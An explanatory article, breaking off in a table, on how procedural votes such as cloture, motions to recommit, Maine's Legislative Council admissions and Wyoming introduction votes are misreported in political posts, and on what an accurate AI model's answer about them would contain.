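# Can language models accurately explain the legislative procedure behind viral political claims?

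## What a recorded vote decides, and how posts misreport it

A bill usually goes through several votes before it becomes law. Most of these votes decide how the legislature will handle the bill, rather than whether it should become law. They settle whether to take it up, how long members may debate it, which changes they may propose, or whether to send it back to a committee. Many of them are roll calls, in which the legislature records each member's choice by name. Roll calls are generally public, so anyone can look up how a politician voted and post it.

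A typical post says that a senator "voted against" something popular, perhaps with a screenshot of the official tally, but leaves out that the vote was on a motion most readers have never heard of. A doubtful reader can paste the post into an AI assistant and ask if it is true. These assistants are built on language models, software that learns from huge amounts of text to write answers. Nobody seems to have measured directly how often the answer is right, since no published standard test covers exactly this task. The evidence has to come from similar tasks, and knowing what a correct answer would contain helps in interpreting it.

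A procedural vote decides how or whether a legislature will deal with a measure. A substantive vote adopts or rejects the measure itself, or a change to its text. When people say someone voted for or against a bill, they usually mean the vote on final passage, which is the substantive vote on the whole bill at the end of debate.

### From introduction to final passage

In the US Congress, a bill is introduced without a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a House member submits the bill electronically or drops it into a wooden box, and the Speaker then refers it to a committee. (Some legislatures do vote this early. If a session is limited to certain business, members may first have to decide whether to admit the bill.) The committee's chair picks the few bills that will get attention. The committee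 may hold hearings on these bills and then a markup, a meeting where its members vote on amendments and finally on whether to report the bill to the full chamber.

The House has two main ways of taking up a bill. It takes up most bills under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote, so a bill can win a clear majority and still fail. For most others, the Rules Committee writes a special rule, a resolution that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. The House votes on the "previous question", which ends debate on the rule, then on the rule itself, and later on any permitted amendments. Just before final passage, the minority party usually offers a motion to recommit, which would send the bill back to committee.

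Before the Senate can amend or pass a bill, it has to agree to take the bill up, often by voting on a motion to proceed. Senators can debate that motion without limit unless the Senate votes to end debate. That vote, called cloture, normally needs three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 senators. The bill may need cloture again later, although final passage takes only a simple majority. A bill with 53 supporters can therefore die without a vote on passage. Members of either chamber may also vote to table a measure, which in American usage generally kills it.

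H.R. 7008, the Stop Insider Trading Act, which would restrict stock trading by members of Congress, went through most of these stages in 2026. The transcript of the Committee on House Administration's *Markup of H.R. 7008, Stop Insider Trading Act* (2026) lists at least seven roll calls in committee. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 7008* (2026) includes the votes on the special rule. The last two House votes appear in the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, July 22nd, 2026* (2026), a party office's log of floor business.

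| Date (2026) | Question | Yes–no | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Rules Committee: let the House vote on a rival stock-trading ban | 4–8 | The rival text got no floor vote |
| 20 July | Rules Committee: report the special rule | 8–4 | The rule went to the House |
| 21 July | House: order the previous question on the rule | 213–209 | Debate on the rule ended |
| 21 July | House: adopt the rule | 214–211 | The bill could come up, closed to floor amendments |
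| 22 July | House: recommit the bill | 211–218 | The bill stayed on the floor |
| 22 July | House: pass the bill | 232–198 | The bill went to the Senate |
| 30 September | Senate: cloture on the motion to proceed | 53–47 | The motion fell short of three-fifths, and the bill stayed off the floor |

Only the 22 July vote on passage decided whether to adopt the bill. The vote on the rule is an especially poor guide to a member's opinion of stock trading, because a member could have voted no over something else in the same resolution. It also set the terms for five other measures, including the annual defense bill and a budget, and required the clerk to attach an unrelated elections bill to the defense bill.

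### Three questions and two errors

A good explanation of a vote says what the motion was, what its success or failure caused, and what a member's vote shows about that member's view of the measure. An assistant can identify the motion correctly but get the consequences wrong, or get both right and then guess at the member's opinion.

The Senate vote on H.R. 7008 is a convenient test. On 11 November 2026 the Senate Republicans' official account on X posted that Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, had "voted against a stock trading ban less than two months ago". The account attached a screenshot of the roll call, which Semblen's *@SenatorBaldwin voted against a stock trading ban less than two months ago* (2026) reproduces. The vote was on cloture on the motion to proceed, and Baldwin voted no. Cloture failed, which kept the bill off the Senate floor. Her vote is consistent with several views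 of a stock-trading ban, including support for a stricter one. Semblen, a site that checks political messages for rhetorical techniques, found none in this post. That is reasonable for a check on language, since the difficulty here comes from the Senate's rules.

Overreading is the error of treating a procedural vote as a vote on the merits of the measure, as in "Senator Susan Collins voted to take up the 2025 tax bill, so she supported its Medicaid cuts." Over-correction is the opposite error of dismissing a procedural vote as meaningless when it had real effects, as in "Baldwin's vote was only procedural, so it did nothing to stop the bill."

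The Collins example comes from a June 2026 campaign ad in which Graham Platner, a Maine Democrat, accused Collins, a Republican, of siding with President Trump on a handout to the rich paid for by cuts to Medicaid and food stamps. Sherman (2026), in *Platner says Collins sided with Trump to cut Medicaid, SNAP*, rated this False for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Platner's campaign had pointed to Collins's vote for the motion to proceed, but Collins had said at the time that this vote did not predict her vote on passage. She backed several amendments to protect Medicaid and, when they failed, voted against the bill. The rating looks right, but telling a reader that her earlier vote was irrelevant would over-correct, because it helped bring to the floor a bill that then passed on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

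### How well procedural votes reveal a member's position

Political scientists can check whether legislators vote as though they hold one position or two, even though they cannot observe what a legislator privately thinks of a bill. Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez (2023) did this for the US House from the 93rd Congress to the 113th (1973 to 2014) in *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*.

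Their model gives each member an "ideal point", β, a position on a single political line that the model infers from the member's votes. The probability that a member votes yes on a particular motion is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ + αβ)))

where μ reflects how readily the motion attracts yes votes in general and α how sharply it divides members along the line. The model allows each member two values of β, one for procedural votes and one for final passage, and estimates the probability that the two are identical. Lipman and colleagues call a member with identical values a "bridge". A second equation, which they fit at the same time, tests whether any of 21 characteristics of members and their districts predict who is a bridge.

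The share of bridges fell during the 1970s and 1980s, then rose steadily from about 1991. Party control was the most consistent predictor. It mattered in 15 of the 21 Houses, and in 14 of those, majority-party members were more likely to vote from the same position on both kinds of motion. The estimated increase in the odds ranged from 3-fold to 435-fold, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Districts also mattered, but in fewer Houses. In more Republican districts, Democrats were less likely to be bridges and Republicans were more likely to be, so members from swing districts tended to vote differently on procedure and passage. Gender and race had no consistent effect.

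These results are evidence against any fixed rule for inferring a member's opinion from a procedural vote. Procedural and final-passage votes usually agree for a majority-party member from a safe seat, but an assistant should be much more cautious about inferring one from the other for a minority-party member from a swing district. Even when the two votes match, they don't prove conviction. Lipman and colleagues suggest that bridges have become more common since the early 1990s either because party leaders gained more influence over final-passage votes or because members in safe districts began to fear primary challenges and so voted with their party on everything. Under either explanation, the two votes match because both follow the party.

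The study has limitations. In the 109th House (2005–2006), the model selected 17 characteristics as relevant, compared with five or fewer in nearly every other House. Lipman and colleagues suspect that scandals among Republican leaders had weakened party discipline, but they concede that the model may fit that House badly. Their data also stop in 2014 and leave out the Senate, where cloture gives procedural votes a different weight. Finally, an ideal point summarizes a member's whole record over a two-year Congress, so it can't explain why the member voted no in a particular vote.

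The House votes on H.R. 7008 show how members' votes on a motion to recommit can differ from their votes on the bill itself. By the House Republican Cloakroom's count, no Democrat voted against the motion to recommit. On the next roll call, 13 Democrats voted to pass the bill. A post could accuse nearly all of those 13 of voting to send a stock-trading ban back to committee, cite a real roll-call number, and lead readers to believe they had voted against the bill.

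### When the vote really was on passage

A final-passage vote is a vote on the measure itself, so in the strict sense nobody can read too much into it. But a measure may contain more than its name suggests.

On 22 July 2026 the X account @bennyjohnson posted that Congress had passed a bill "banning members of Congress and their spouses from trading individual stocks", and that 198 Democrats had voted against it. The vote count is correct, but only the House had passed the bill. The bill also would not ban all trading. *The Republican-controlled House just passed a stock trading bill* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would bar members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying individual stocks. They could keep the shares they already own and sell them after seven days' public notice. The bill would not cover the president or vice president.

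The larger omission is the bill's third section. Payne wrote in *Fact Check*, an article for the site Lead Stories, that this section would require photo identification to vote in federal elections, in person or by mail. Payne concluded that a lawmaker who voted no may have opposed the voter-ID rule, the stock-trading ban, or both.

Even that list is incomplete. In the floor debate, which the Congressional Record prints in full, Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said she supported voter ID and a ban on members trading stocks, but would vote against the bill because it was not an honest attempt at either. She complained that the trading provisions were too weak and the list of acceptable IDs too narrow. Joseph Morelle of New York, who led the Democratic side, also objected to the timing, because the ID rule would take effect on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections. Seth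 Magaziner of Rhode Island, who moved to recommit, entered into the record the text of a stricter ban that would also cover the president. He said that 190 members had signed on to it and that House rules prevented him from offering it with his motion.

But Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who had wanted members to sell their holdings, told colleagues that they could not "hide behind" the voter-ID provision to justify opposing the trading restrictions. Bryan Steil, the bill's sponsor, said that critics were complaining both that it did too much and that it did too little. He also said it was the first bill on the subject to reach the House floor. Thirteen Democrats supported it. A member who privately disliked the restrictions would have had reason to vote no and blame voter ID, and the roll call would record that vote the same way as Houlahan's.

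The recorded vote cannot establish the Republicans' motives either. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who voted for the bill, wrote that his party had added voter ID so that Democrats would vote against the stock-trading ban and Republicans could use the vote in the November election. His accusation is worth reporting because it comes from inside the party, but it should be attributed to him. Roy, who also voted yes, said only that he would have preferred a separate vote on stock trading.

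An assistant answering fairly about the @bennyjohnson post would therefore confirm that 198 House Democrats voted against the bill, say what else was in it, and decline to conclude that they oppose a ban. It could easily miss the bill's other contents, because the Senate's roll-call page describes H.R. 7008 as a bill about restrictions on stocks "and for other purposes", a phrase that covers the voter-ID rule without naming it.

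### What an assistant has to do

Suppose a reader pastes in the post about Baldwin and asks whether it is true. The assistant must first find the vote, which is easy when the screenshot shows a date and a roll-call number and much harder when a post contains only the words "voted against". It must then apply the Senate's rules, or it may wrongly report that a motion with 53 votes in favor and 47 against succeeded. When it judges the claim, it should do more than answer "true" or "false", which would leave out most of what the reader needs. To explain Baldwin's reasons, it should rely on what she said about the vote, and say so if it finds nothing. Finally, it has to hold the Republican post about Baldwin to the same standard as the Democratic ad about Collins.

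## Votes on whether a bill may enter a session

Unlike Congress, some state legislatures require a bill to win a vote before it can enter a short session with a budget to finish. Wyoming has this rule in its constitution. Its legislature may meet for at most 40 working days in a calendar year and devotes its even-year sessions to the budget. According to FindLaw's *Wyoming Constitution Art. 3, § 6. Compensation of members; duration of sessions*, no other bill may be introduced in a budget session "unless placed on call by a two-thirds vote of either house". Wyoming Public Media's *House didn't consider 24% of proposed bills* (2026) reports that members still filed 335 other bills for the 2026 session, which would leave little time for the budget without a filter.

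The Sun Journal explains that Maine's constitution limits the second of the legislature's two regular sessions to budget matters, emergency legislation and a few other categories, such as bills from the governor. The Legislative Council, a panel of ten party leaders from both chambers, decides which bill requests from other legislators to admit. Sponsors therefore tend to argue that their bills are urgent. In 2023 Senator Nicole Grohoski asked the council to admit a bill on the use of AI in state decisions, calling it an emergency. The council rejected her request by six votes to four, Othot (2023) reported in *Legislative Council Blocks Proposal to Prevent Advanced Artificial Intelligence from Interfering*.

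A request to the council needs six yes votes however many members attend, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The Maine Legislative Council's *Legislative Council Action on Legislative Bill Requests* (2025) lists several requests that failed on 20 November 2025 despite votes of 5–4 in favor, and one that failed despite a vote of 5–3 in favor. An assistant that assumes a simple majority is enough would wrongly conclude that these requests passed.

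| | Maine, second regular session | Wyoming, budget session |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Ten party leaders | Every member of the chamber |
| What they vote on | A request, often with no drafted bill | A drafted bill |
| Yes votes needed | Six | Two-thirds (42 in the House in 2026) |
| Exempt from the vote | Bills carried over from the earlier session, among others | The budget bill |
| Second chance | Appeal to the council | Refile before the deadline |

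### The claim about AI-generated abuse images

On 23 October 2025, Maine's Legislative Council voted on request LR 2652, "An Act to Make Artificial Intelligence-generated Child Pornography Illegal". The request failed on a 5–5 tie. The Maine Wire, a conservative news site, ran the headline "Maine Democrats Vote Down Proposed Bill to Ban AI Child Porn". A few days later, Othot (2025) wrote on the same site, in *Maine's Legislative Council Cherry Picks Which Proposals Will and Won't be Considered*, that five Democrats had "voted to kill" the proposal.

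Both statements are close to accurate. "Maine Democrats" refers loosely to five people, but they did vote no, and the request failed. A reader could easily conclude from this that the party wants these images to stay legal, and that is the claim an assistant would have to judge.

The October results in the Maine Legislative Council's *Legislative Council Action on Legislative Bill Requests* (2025) give each member's vote. Five Democrats voted no: House Speaker Ryan Fecteau, Senate President Mattie Daughtry, Matt Moonen, Teresa Pierce and Jill Duson. The sixth, Lori Gramlich, voted yes, as did the four Republicans: Billy Bob Faulkingham, Katrina Smith, Trey Stewart and Matthew Harrington. The sponsor, Amy Roeder of Bangor, is also a Democrat, but the council's list gives no party for sponsors. An assistant that read only that page could therefore assume Democrats had blocked a Republican proposal.

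### What a no vote meant that morning

According to the Maine Legislative Council's *Legislative Council Meeting Summary* (2025), members considered 258 requests in a meeting that ran from 9:04 to 10:54, which left an average of less than 26 seconds for each. They admitted 82. Othot notes that they voted without debate because the requests were not yet full bills.

Most requests failed, and more than 40 failed unanimously. Those included a Republican's request to ban the sale of lab-grown meat, a Democrat's request to ban face masks for law enforcement officers, and four requests to carry out recommendations of the state's AI task force.

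Leaders even voted down their own requests. Fecteau joined the other nine in rejecting his proposal on housing density and accessory dwelling units, and Moonen did the same with his proposal on tobacco sales in grocery stores that contain pharmacies. In both cases the council admitted another member's request on a similar subject, so the two leaders were probably removing duplicates. That could also explain the vote on LR 2652, because the legislature already had a bill on AI-generated abuse images. But the council did not apply any such rule consistently, since it admitted two requests on AI and mental health that same morning.

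A no vote in October was also weak evidence that a member opposed the idea behind a request. Sponsors could appeal by 5 November and explain their proposals in more detail, and on 20 November the council admitted 16 of the 81 requests on its appeal list. One of the 16 sought to hold people accountable for commercial sexual exploitation and human trafficking. It had failed 3–7 in October, opposed by the same five Democrats who voted against LR 2652 and two Republicans, Faulkingham and Stewart. In November it passed 9–0. Faulkingham was absent, and the other six members who had opposed it voted yes. That vote would have undercut any October post claiming that the seven leaders wanted to protect traffickers.

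LR 2652 tied 5–5 in October. At least four other requests with the same tied vote were admitted in November, but LR 2652 was not on the appeal list. Roeder appealed only a different request, about death certificates for people with no fixed address, and lost 3–6. She may have thought the existing bill made LR 2652 unnecessary, but that is a guess.

The minutes record no reasons for any of the votes on requests, but leaders sometimes explain their votes afterwards. When the council rejected the mask ban again on appeal, Daughtry told the Sun Journal in a statement that states have limited power to regulate federal agencies and that she wanted laws that would hold up in court. An assistant should not use this explanation for LR 2652, even though a ban on AI-generated images also raises constitutional problems, because Daughtry was talking about a different proposal.

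### The bill lawmakers already had

Representative Amy Kuhn, a Democrat from Falmouth, had proposed a ban on AI-generated abuse images earlier in 2025. Lawmakers worried that it was unconstitutional. In 2002 the US Supreme Court had ruled that the First Amendment protects some sexual images that only appear to show children. Lawmakers passed a narrower measure, LD 1944. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) explains that this measure treats spreading altered images as harassment under the state's "revenge porn" law. Lawmakers carried the broader proposal, LD 524, over to the next session, so it did not need the council's permission.

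It is a little unclear how active LD 524 was in October 2025. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported on 7 November that lawmakers had abandoned the idea and then decided to bring it back after the paper's reporting that fall. The same story, in The Maine Monitor's *Maine lawmakers have a second chance to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse*, adds that Kuhn's revision was "already in the works" when Democratic leaders refused a new bill. These accounts can both be true. An assistant can safely say that LD 524 existed when the council voted, but it should not say that the five Democrats voted no because of it unless it finds one of them saying so.

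The revised bill tried to avoid the constitutional problem by relying on obscenity law, since the First Amendment does not protect obscene material. Police and prosecutors supported it at the committee hearing in November, according to the Sun Journal. The Maine Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers called it "well-intentioned but dangerously overbroad" and warned that it could still violate the First Amendment where no actual child was involved. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in January 2026, according to Maine House Democrats' *Legislative committee advances Kuhn bill to strengthen protections*.

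LD 524 became law as an emergency measure on 16 April 2026. The Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026) explains what it changed. Maine's crimes of creating, possessing and disseminating child sexual abuse material now cover two further kinds of image:

- images that someone has created or modified so that they appear to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct
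- obscene images, including AI-generated ones, that appear to show a minor in such conduct, whether or not the child is identifiable

The law's official citation is Public Law 2025, chapter 719. An assistant that relied on the year in the citation could wrongly conclude that the ban was already in force when the council voted.

### What the critics get right

The five no votes did stop LR 2652, and one more yes vote would have admitted it to the session. A rejected request gets no public hearing, committee work session or vote in the full legislature.

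Maine law did have a gap. In the summer of 2025, a man photographed children at a soccer game in Maine and used AI to turn the photos into sexually explicit images. Davis writes that police knew who he was but could not charge him under state law. Lieutenant Jason Richards, who commanded the Maine State Police's computer crimes unit, told the Bangor Daily News in September 2025 that his team was seeing more AI-generated material and could do nothing about it. The Maine Monitor counted 28 other states that had already banned creating such images.

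The limits on the session do not fully excuse the vote either. That same morning, all six Democrats voted to admit two requests about agricultural fairs, and a ban on AI-generated abuse images looks much more like an emergency than either of those requests.

The critics' case is weaker on consequences, because the five no votes seem unlikely to have kept the images legal for any longer. The session did not open until 7 January 2026, so admitting LR 2652 in October could not have changed the law before then. Roeder's proposal was also behind LD 524, which had a committee hearing three weeks after the council's vote. Still, nobody knew in October that LD 524 would pass. Constitutional doubts had already delayed it once, and a second bill would have been some insurance against another failure.

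Faulkingham, the House Republican leader, led the criticism of the Democrats. He declined through a spokesperson to say whether he supported LD 524, but repeated that he wanted AI-generated abuse images to be illegal. An assistant should report both facts and not treat his refusal to comment on the bill as evidence against his stated position.

### When admission decides a bill's fate

Failing an admission vote can end a bill that, unlike LR 2652, has no substitute already under way. On 9 February 2026, the first day of its budget session, Wyoming's legislature introduced about 72 bills and killed 33, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers kill dozens of bills on budget session's first day*. The bills killed included a ban on ballot drop boxes, a repeal of residential property taxes and a plan to dissolve the state's economic development agency.

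Members could refile a failed bill until 11 February, but by the end of that week more than half of the 200 House bills were no longer under consideration. The House had never considered 48 of them, Wyoming Public Media reported. If a post accused a member of voting against one of those 48 bills, there would be no introduction vote to support the claim.

The two-thirds rule gives a minority unusual power. Ken Chestek, a Democratic representative, told Wyoming Public Radio that introduction votes are his party's only opportunity for "any real influence on legislation", a remark that KHOL (2026) also carried. Republicans use the rule too. In 2024 the Wyoming Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservatives, did not control the House but had enough votes to stop 13 committee bills. By 2026 it had the majority and lost many of its own bills. WyoFile's *Wyoming Freedom Caucus calls foul on committee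 bill decimation* (2026) quotes the caucus's complaint that Democrats and other Republicans had "teamed up to kill election integrity bills", and the no votes did kill them.

Introduction votes have not always mattered this much. Pomeroy's *Resolution seeks to change state constitution, eliminate two-third introductory vote* (2020) reported that Mike Greear, a Republican representative, called them a waste of time because "very few bills fail introduction". The House approved a proposal to ask voters to abolish them. Four years later, Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers and advocates grapple with early fallout of committee bills* (2024) described the number of committee bills that failed introduction as unprecedented. An assistant that relied on older descriptions of the rule could easily tell a reader, wrongly, that a Wyoming introduction vote is a formality.

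Some of the roll calls are also hard to interpret because they cover many bills at once. Both chambers used consent lists on opening day, which let members introduce a group of uncontested bills with a single vote and no debate. Any member can ask to remove a bill from the list for a separate vote. A yes vote on the whole list is therefore weak evidence that a member supports any particular bill on it. At most, it suggests that the member did not object to any of the bills strongly enough to ask for its removal.

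Wyoming's school funding bill, HB 110, is the closest parallel to the Maine case. A majority voted to introduce it on opening day, 41 to 21, but it needed 42 votes and failed. The opponents included several Democrats and a few moderate Republicans, according to WyoFile's *School funding bill dies in Wyoming House* (2026).

The bill would have raised teachers' pay, but it would also have increased class sizes and forced school districts into the state's health insurance plan, and many educators disliked it. The Wyoming Education Association had brought the lawsuit in which a court found that the state was underfunding its schools. Its president said the vote showed that lawmakers were listening to people who knew the bill fell short. Landon Brown, a Republican, thought the House should have taken up the bill and tried to improve it. A post could say that the members who voted against taking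 it up "voted against funding schools", and the roll call would seem to support that claim.

As in Maine, the legislature had another bill on the same subject. The Senate voted 31–0 on 13 February to introduce a near copy, SF 81 (Wyoming Legislature, *K-12 public school finance-2*, 2026). The bill became law without the governor's signature and raised school funding by about $114.1 million for the 2026–27 school year, according to a Wyoming Legislature summary (2026).

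The failure of HB 110 therefore did not stop school funding, but it may have affected the final policy. The official title of HB 110, in Wyoming Legislature's *K-12 public school finance* (2026), includes a requirement for districts to join the state insurance plan, while the title of SF 81 does not. The House vote may have encouraged lawmakers to drop an unpopular provision, although the titles alone cannot prove it.

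### A model answer

Suppose a reader who has seen the headline about LR 2652 asks an assistant, "Did Maine Democrats vote to keep this legal?" In the answer below, the bold sentences prevent overreading and the italic ones prevent over-correction.

> **No. The vote was on whether to admit a new proposal to Maine's 2026 session, not on whether AI-generated child sexual abuse images should be legal.** *It did have a real effect: on 23 October 2025, five of the six Democrats on the Legislative Council voted no, and the proposal failed 5–5, one vote short.* *Police had complained that a gap in state law kept them from acting on such images.* **But the sponsor was a Democrat, the sixth Democrat voted yes, and lawmakers had already carried over a similar Democratic bill, LD 524.** **It became law on 16 April 2026.** **The council recorded no reasons for the no votes, so they don't show what those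 five members thought of a ban.**

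## Votes to refer a measure to committee or send it back

After a bill is introduced, it normally goes to a committee, usually without a vote. In the US House, for example, the Speaker refers new bills. A vote can happen later if a member moves to send the bill from the floor to a committee. *House Practice*, a guide to House procedure, gives the wording of this motion as to "refer (or commit or recommit)" the bill to a named committee. The motion may not include argument or explanation, so an assistant can't tell from its text why the member made it.

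A motion to send a bill to committee can help the bill or stop it, because a committee generally doesn't have to act on what it receives. The chair can hold hearings and fix the text, or leave the bill alone until the session ends. To tell which is happening, an assistant has to find out who runs the committee, whether they support the bill, and what happened to it afterwards.

### A referral with no vote

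In January 2022, a Facebook user wrote, "It begins. Wisconsin Assembly votes to remove electoral votes from Biden." PolitiFact rated the claim False in *Wisconsin legislators did not vote to remove Biden's electoral votes* (Cercone, 2022).

Timothy Ramthun, a Republican who denied that Biden had won, had offered a resolution on 25 January to recall the state's ten electoral votes. The Assembly treated it as "privileged", a category for resolutions about the legislature's own members, procedures or organization. A member who has the floor can offer one at any time. The Assembly may then take it up at once, unless the presiding officer sends it to a committee or puts it on the calendar. Ramthun's resolution went to the Rules Committee, and nobody voted on it.

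The Facebook post linked to an article headlined "Wisconsin Assembly Votes to Withdraw Its 10 Electors for Joe Biden". That article relied on a Gateway Pundit report that the Assembly had voted to advance the resolution. No such vote took place, and the headline described it as a vote to withdraw the electors.

An assistant that has learned to be wary of claims about procedural votes could easily answer, "That was only a vote to send the resolution to committee," which accepts the invented vote. The assistant has to establish whether any vote took place. A missing roll call doesn't settle that, because legislatures also take voice votes, which leave no record of individual choices. Better evidence comes from Jim Steineke, the Republican majority leader, who said there had been no vote, and from the Assembly's rules, which allow a referral without one.

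Steineke also chaired the Rules Committee, and he wrote that there was "ZERO chance I will advance this illegal resolution". The referral was an ordinary step, but it effectively killed the resolution. Steineke simplified the procedure when he explained that a privileged resolution "has to be referred to committee", because the rule also allowed the Assembly to debate it immediately. Cercone writes that Steineke made the referral himself, but the rule gives that power to the presiding officer. An assistant would be safer naming the committee than the person who chose it.

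### How the US House changed the motion to recommit

Solomon (2025), in *The Motion to Recommit in the House*, explains that the Speaker must give opponents of a bill priority in offering the motion to recommit, starting with the minority leader or someone the leader has chosen. When the House first considers a bill under a special rule, the majority cannot take away their chance to offer the motion. Members offer it about half the time they can, and it almost always fails, typically along party lines.

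Until 2021, a member offering a motion to recommit could include instructions for the committee to report the bill back "forthwith" with a particular amendment. In practice the bill never left the floor, so a vote on such a motion was very close to a vote on the amendment. When the House adopted one on H.R. 2102 in the 110th Congress (2007–2008), the committee chair immediately reported the bill back with the amendment, and the House agreed to the amendment by voice vote.

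The Democratic majority abolished these instructions at the start of 2021, along with the ten minutes of debate on the motion. Republicans had denounced the change, but they kept it after winning the House. An assistant therefore needs the date of the vote to judge a claim. "She voted against the amendment" might fairly describe a recommittal vote in 2019, but not one in 2022.

Members of the minority, whichever party it is, still try to attach a policy to the vote. They describe the amendment they would have offered and ask to have its text printed in the Congressional Record beside the motion. Solomon notes that they often draft it as if it were a motion with instructions, but the House does not vote on it. Magaziner had his stricter stock-trading ban printed this way in July 2026, so an ad claiming that the Republicans who voted against his motion rejected that ban would be misleading.

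Even a successful motion to recommit may only delay a bill. Just one succeeded between the rule change and June 2025. That was on 1 May 2024, when six Republicans joined the Democrats to recommit a mining bill, H.R. 2925, by 210 votes to 204. The House passed the bill a week later, 216–195.

But a vote to recommit is sometimes decent evidence of what members think. In 2024 a Republican moved to recommit a Ukraine aid bill that every voting Democrat supported. The motion failed 88–336. All 88 yes votes came from Republicans, many of whom opposed the aid, so it would be an over-correction to tell a reader that the vote revealed nothing.

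### The Iron Dome advertisements

In May 2021 the American Action Network, a conservative group with ties to House Republican leaders, ran ads against several Democrats over Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense system. *Republican ad attacks Sherrill for voting against GOP amendment* (Biryukov, 2021) includes the script of the ad about Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey. In it, the group claimed that when Congress "had the chance to increase funding for Iron Dome", she voted against it.

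The vote took place on 20 May, when the House was about to pass H.R. 3237, a $1.9 billion bill for Capitol security after the attack of 6 January. Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, moved to recommit it. The Congressional Record transcript, *Emergency Security Supplemental to Respond to January 6th Appropriations Act, 2021* (2021), shows that the clerk read out a one-sentence motion to send the bill to the Committee on Appropriations, which did not mention Israel. The motion failed 209–218. Every Democrat who voted opposed it, as did one Republican, Thomas Massie.

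Directly below that sentence is a long passage that would have replaced the whole bill with $500 million for Israeli missile defense, including $73 million for Iron Dome. Gonzales had no power to make this passage part of his motion. But an assistant that finds the page could easily mistake it for the motion's instructions, because it looks exactly like them. The only sign that it isn't is a short line introducing it as "the material previously referred to" by Gonzales.

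If the motion had passed, the committee could have ignored his text. So the 209 members who voted yes were not voting for Iron Dome money, and Sherrill was not voting against it.

Democrats who wanted the Capitol bill to pass had an obvious reason to vote against recommitting it, because that would have taken it off the floor. The bill passed by a single vote, 213–212. But that reason doesn't explain the votes of Massie and three Democrats (Cori Bush, Ilhan Omar and Ayanna Pressley), who opposed recommitting the bill and then voted against passing it.

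Elaine Luria, a Virginia Democrat whom the group also targeted, called the attacks "a flat-out lie". Jewish Insider's *House Dems respond to GOP ads accusing them of opposing security funding* (2021) notes that she, Sherrill and two other targets had signed a letter that year supporting continued US aid to Israel without conditions. The letter is much better evidence of their position than the recommittal vote. A spokesperson for AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, told Jewish Insider that AIPAC takes no position on this kind of motion.

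The ad was right about the timing when it claimed that Sherrill voted no while rockets were falling on Israeli cities. The Congressional Record puts the vote before noon on Thursday, and by Biryukov's own account the ceasefire began that evening. But Biryukov dated the vote to Friday and objected that the ceasefire had already begun. An assistant that relied on the article would wrongly dispute the ad's timing.

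### The Republican reply

Republicans had a legitimate grievance about the rule change. *The Motion to Recommit in the House of Representatives*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the House gave the minority party this motion so that it could "have a vote upon its position upon great public questions". Before 2021, Gonzales could have tried to use instructions in the motion to get a vote on an amendment. Democrats abolished that option, so their objection a few months later that no vote on Iron Dome had taken place was somewhat self-serving. When Democrats announced the change, Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, said they were afraid of losing "absolute control of the House".

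The Washington Free Beacon's *House Dems Reject Measure To Boost Israeli Security Aid* said the measure "would have paved the way" for emergency money, which is the strongest claim the facts might support. Even that claim depends on a committee with a Democratic majority choosing to adopt Gonzales's text. The grievance also doesn't change what members voted on in May 2021. Even under the old rule, the vote would not have been a simple test of support for Israel, because Gonzales's text deleted all the Capitol security money, and a member who wanted to fund both could have voted no.

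Jamie Dupree, a columnist who had covered Congress for four decades, overcorrected in *Republicans invent U.S. House votes to attack Democrats* (Dupree, 2021). He correctly explained that the House had not voted on money for Israel, but he called the votes in the attacks "imaginary", when the House did hold a vote on 20 May, with a roll-call number and a list of names. An assistant that repeated his phrase to a reader holding a screenshot of the tally would needlessly lose that reader's trust. It should confirm that Sherrill voted no and then explain what she voted on.

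In September 2021, Rosa DeLauro, the Democrat who chaired the Appropriations Committee, introduced a bill with $1 billion for Iron Dome, nearly 14 times the amount in Gonzales's text. But The Washington Times (2021) reported that this came after progressives had pulled the money from a bill to keep the government funded. The ads misrepresented the May vote, but an assistant shouldn't tell readers that every Democrat supported the funding.

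The Foundation for Middle East Peace describes House Republicans using motions to recommit against Democrats over Iron Dome throughout that summer. The tactic also spread to bills unrelated to Israel's budget. When the House considered repealing its 2002 authorization for the use of military force, another motion to recommit failed, and Chad Gilmartin wrote in a post reproduced by Townhall (2021) that 217 House Democrats had "voted AGAINST reaffirming U.S. support for Israel's self-defense". By then the House could not vote on such a reaffirmation through a motion to recommit, so an assistant that knows the 2021 rule can explain the problem with the claim even if it has never seen the post before.

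### The European Parliament and the Mercosur agreement

A legislature can also refer a measure to a court. On 21 January 2026, the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the EU's trade and partnership agreement with four countries of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, was compatible with the EU's founding treaties. The resolution passed 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur* (2026). Parliament has to consent before the EU can conclude the agreement, and its vote on consent now has to wait for the Court's opinion.

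One of the two main legal doubts about the EU-Mercosur deal concerns the Commission's decision to split off the trade part so that it would not need approval from national parliaments. The other concerns a mechanism that lets Mercosur countries take compensatory measures if new EU rules reduce their exports. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court* explains that some members supported the request as a legal precaution, without rejecting the agreement.

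A yes vote here was a vote to ask the Court of Justice for an opinion on the Mercosur deal. An assistant that finds "for" beside a member's name and "Mercosur" in the title could report the opposite of what happened. The member's political group is not a reliable guide either, as the vote count in HowTheyVote.eu's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) shows.

| Political group | For referral | Against | Abstained |
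|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 43 | 135 | 2 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 35 | 90 | 0 |
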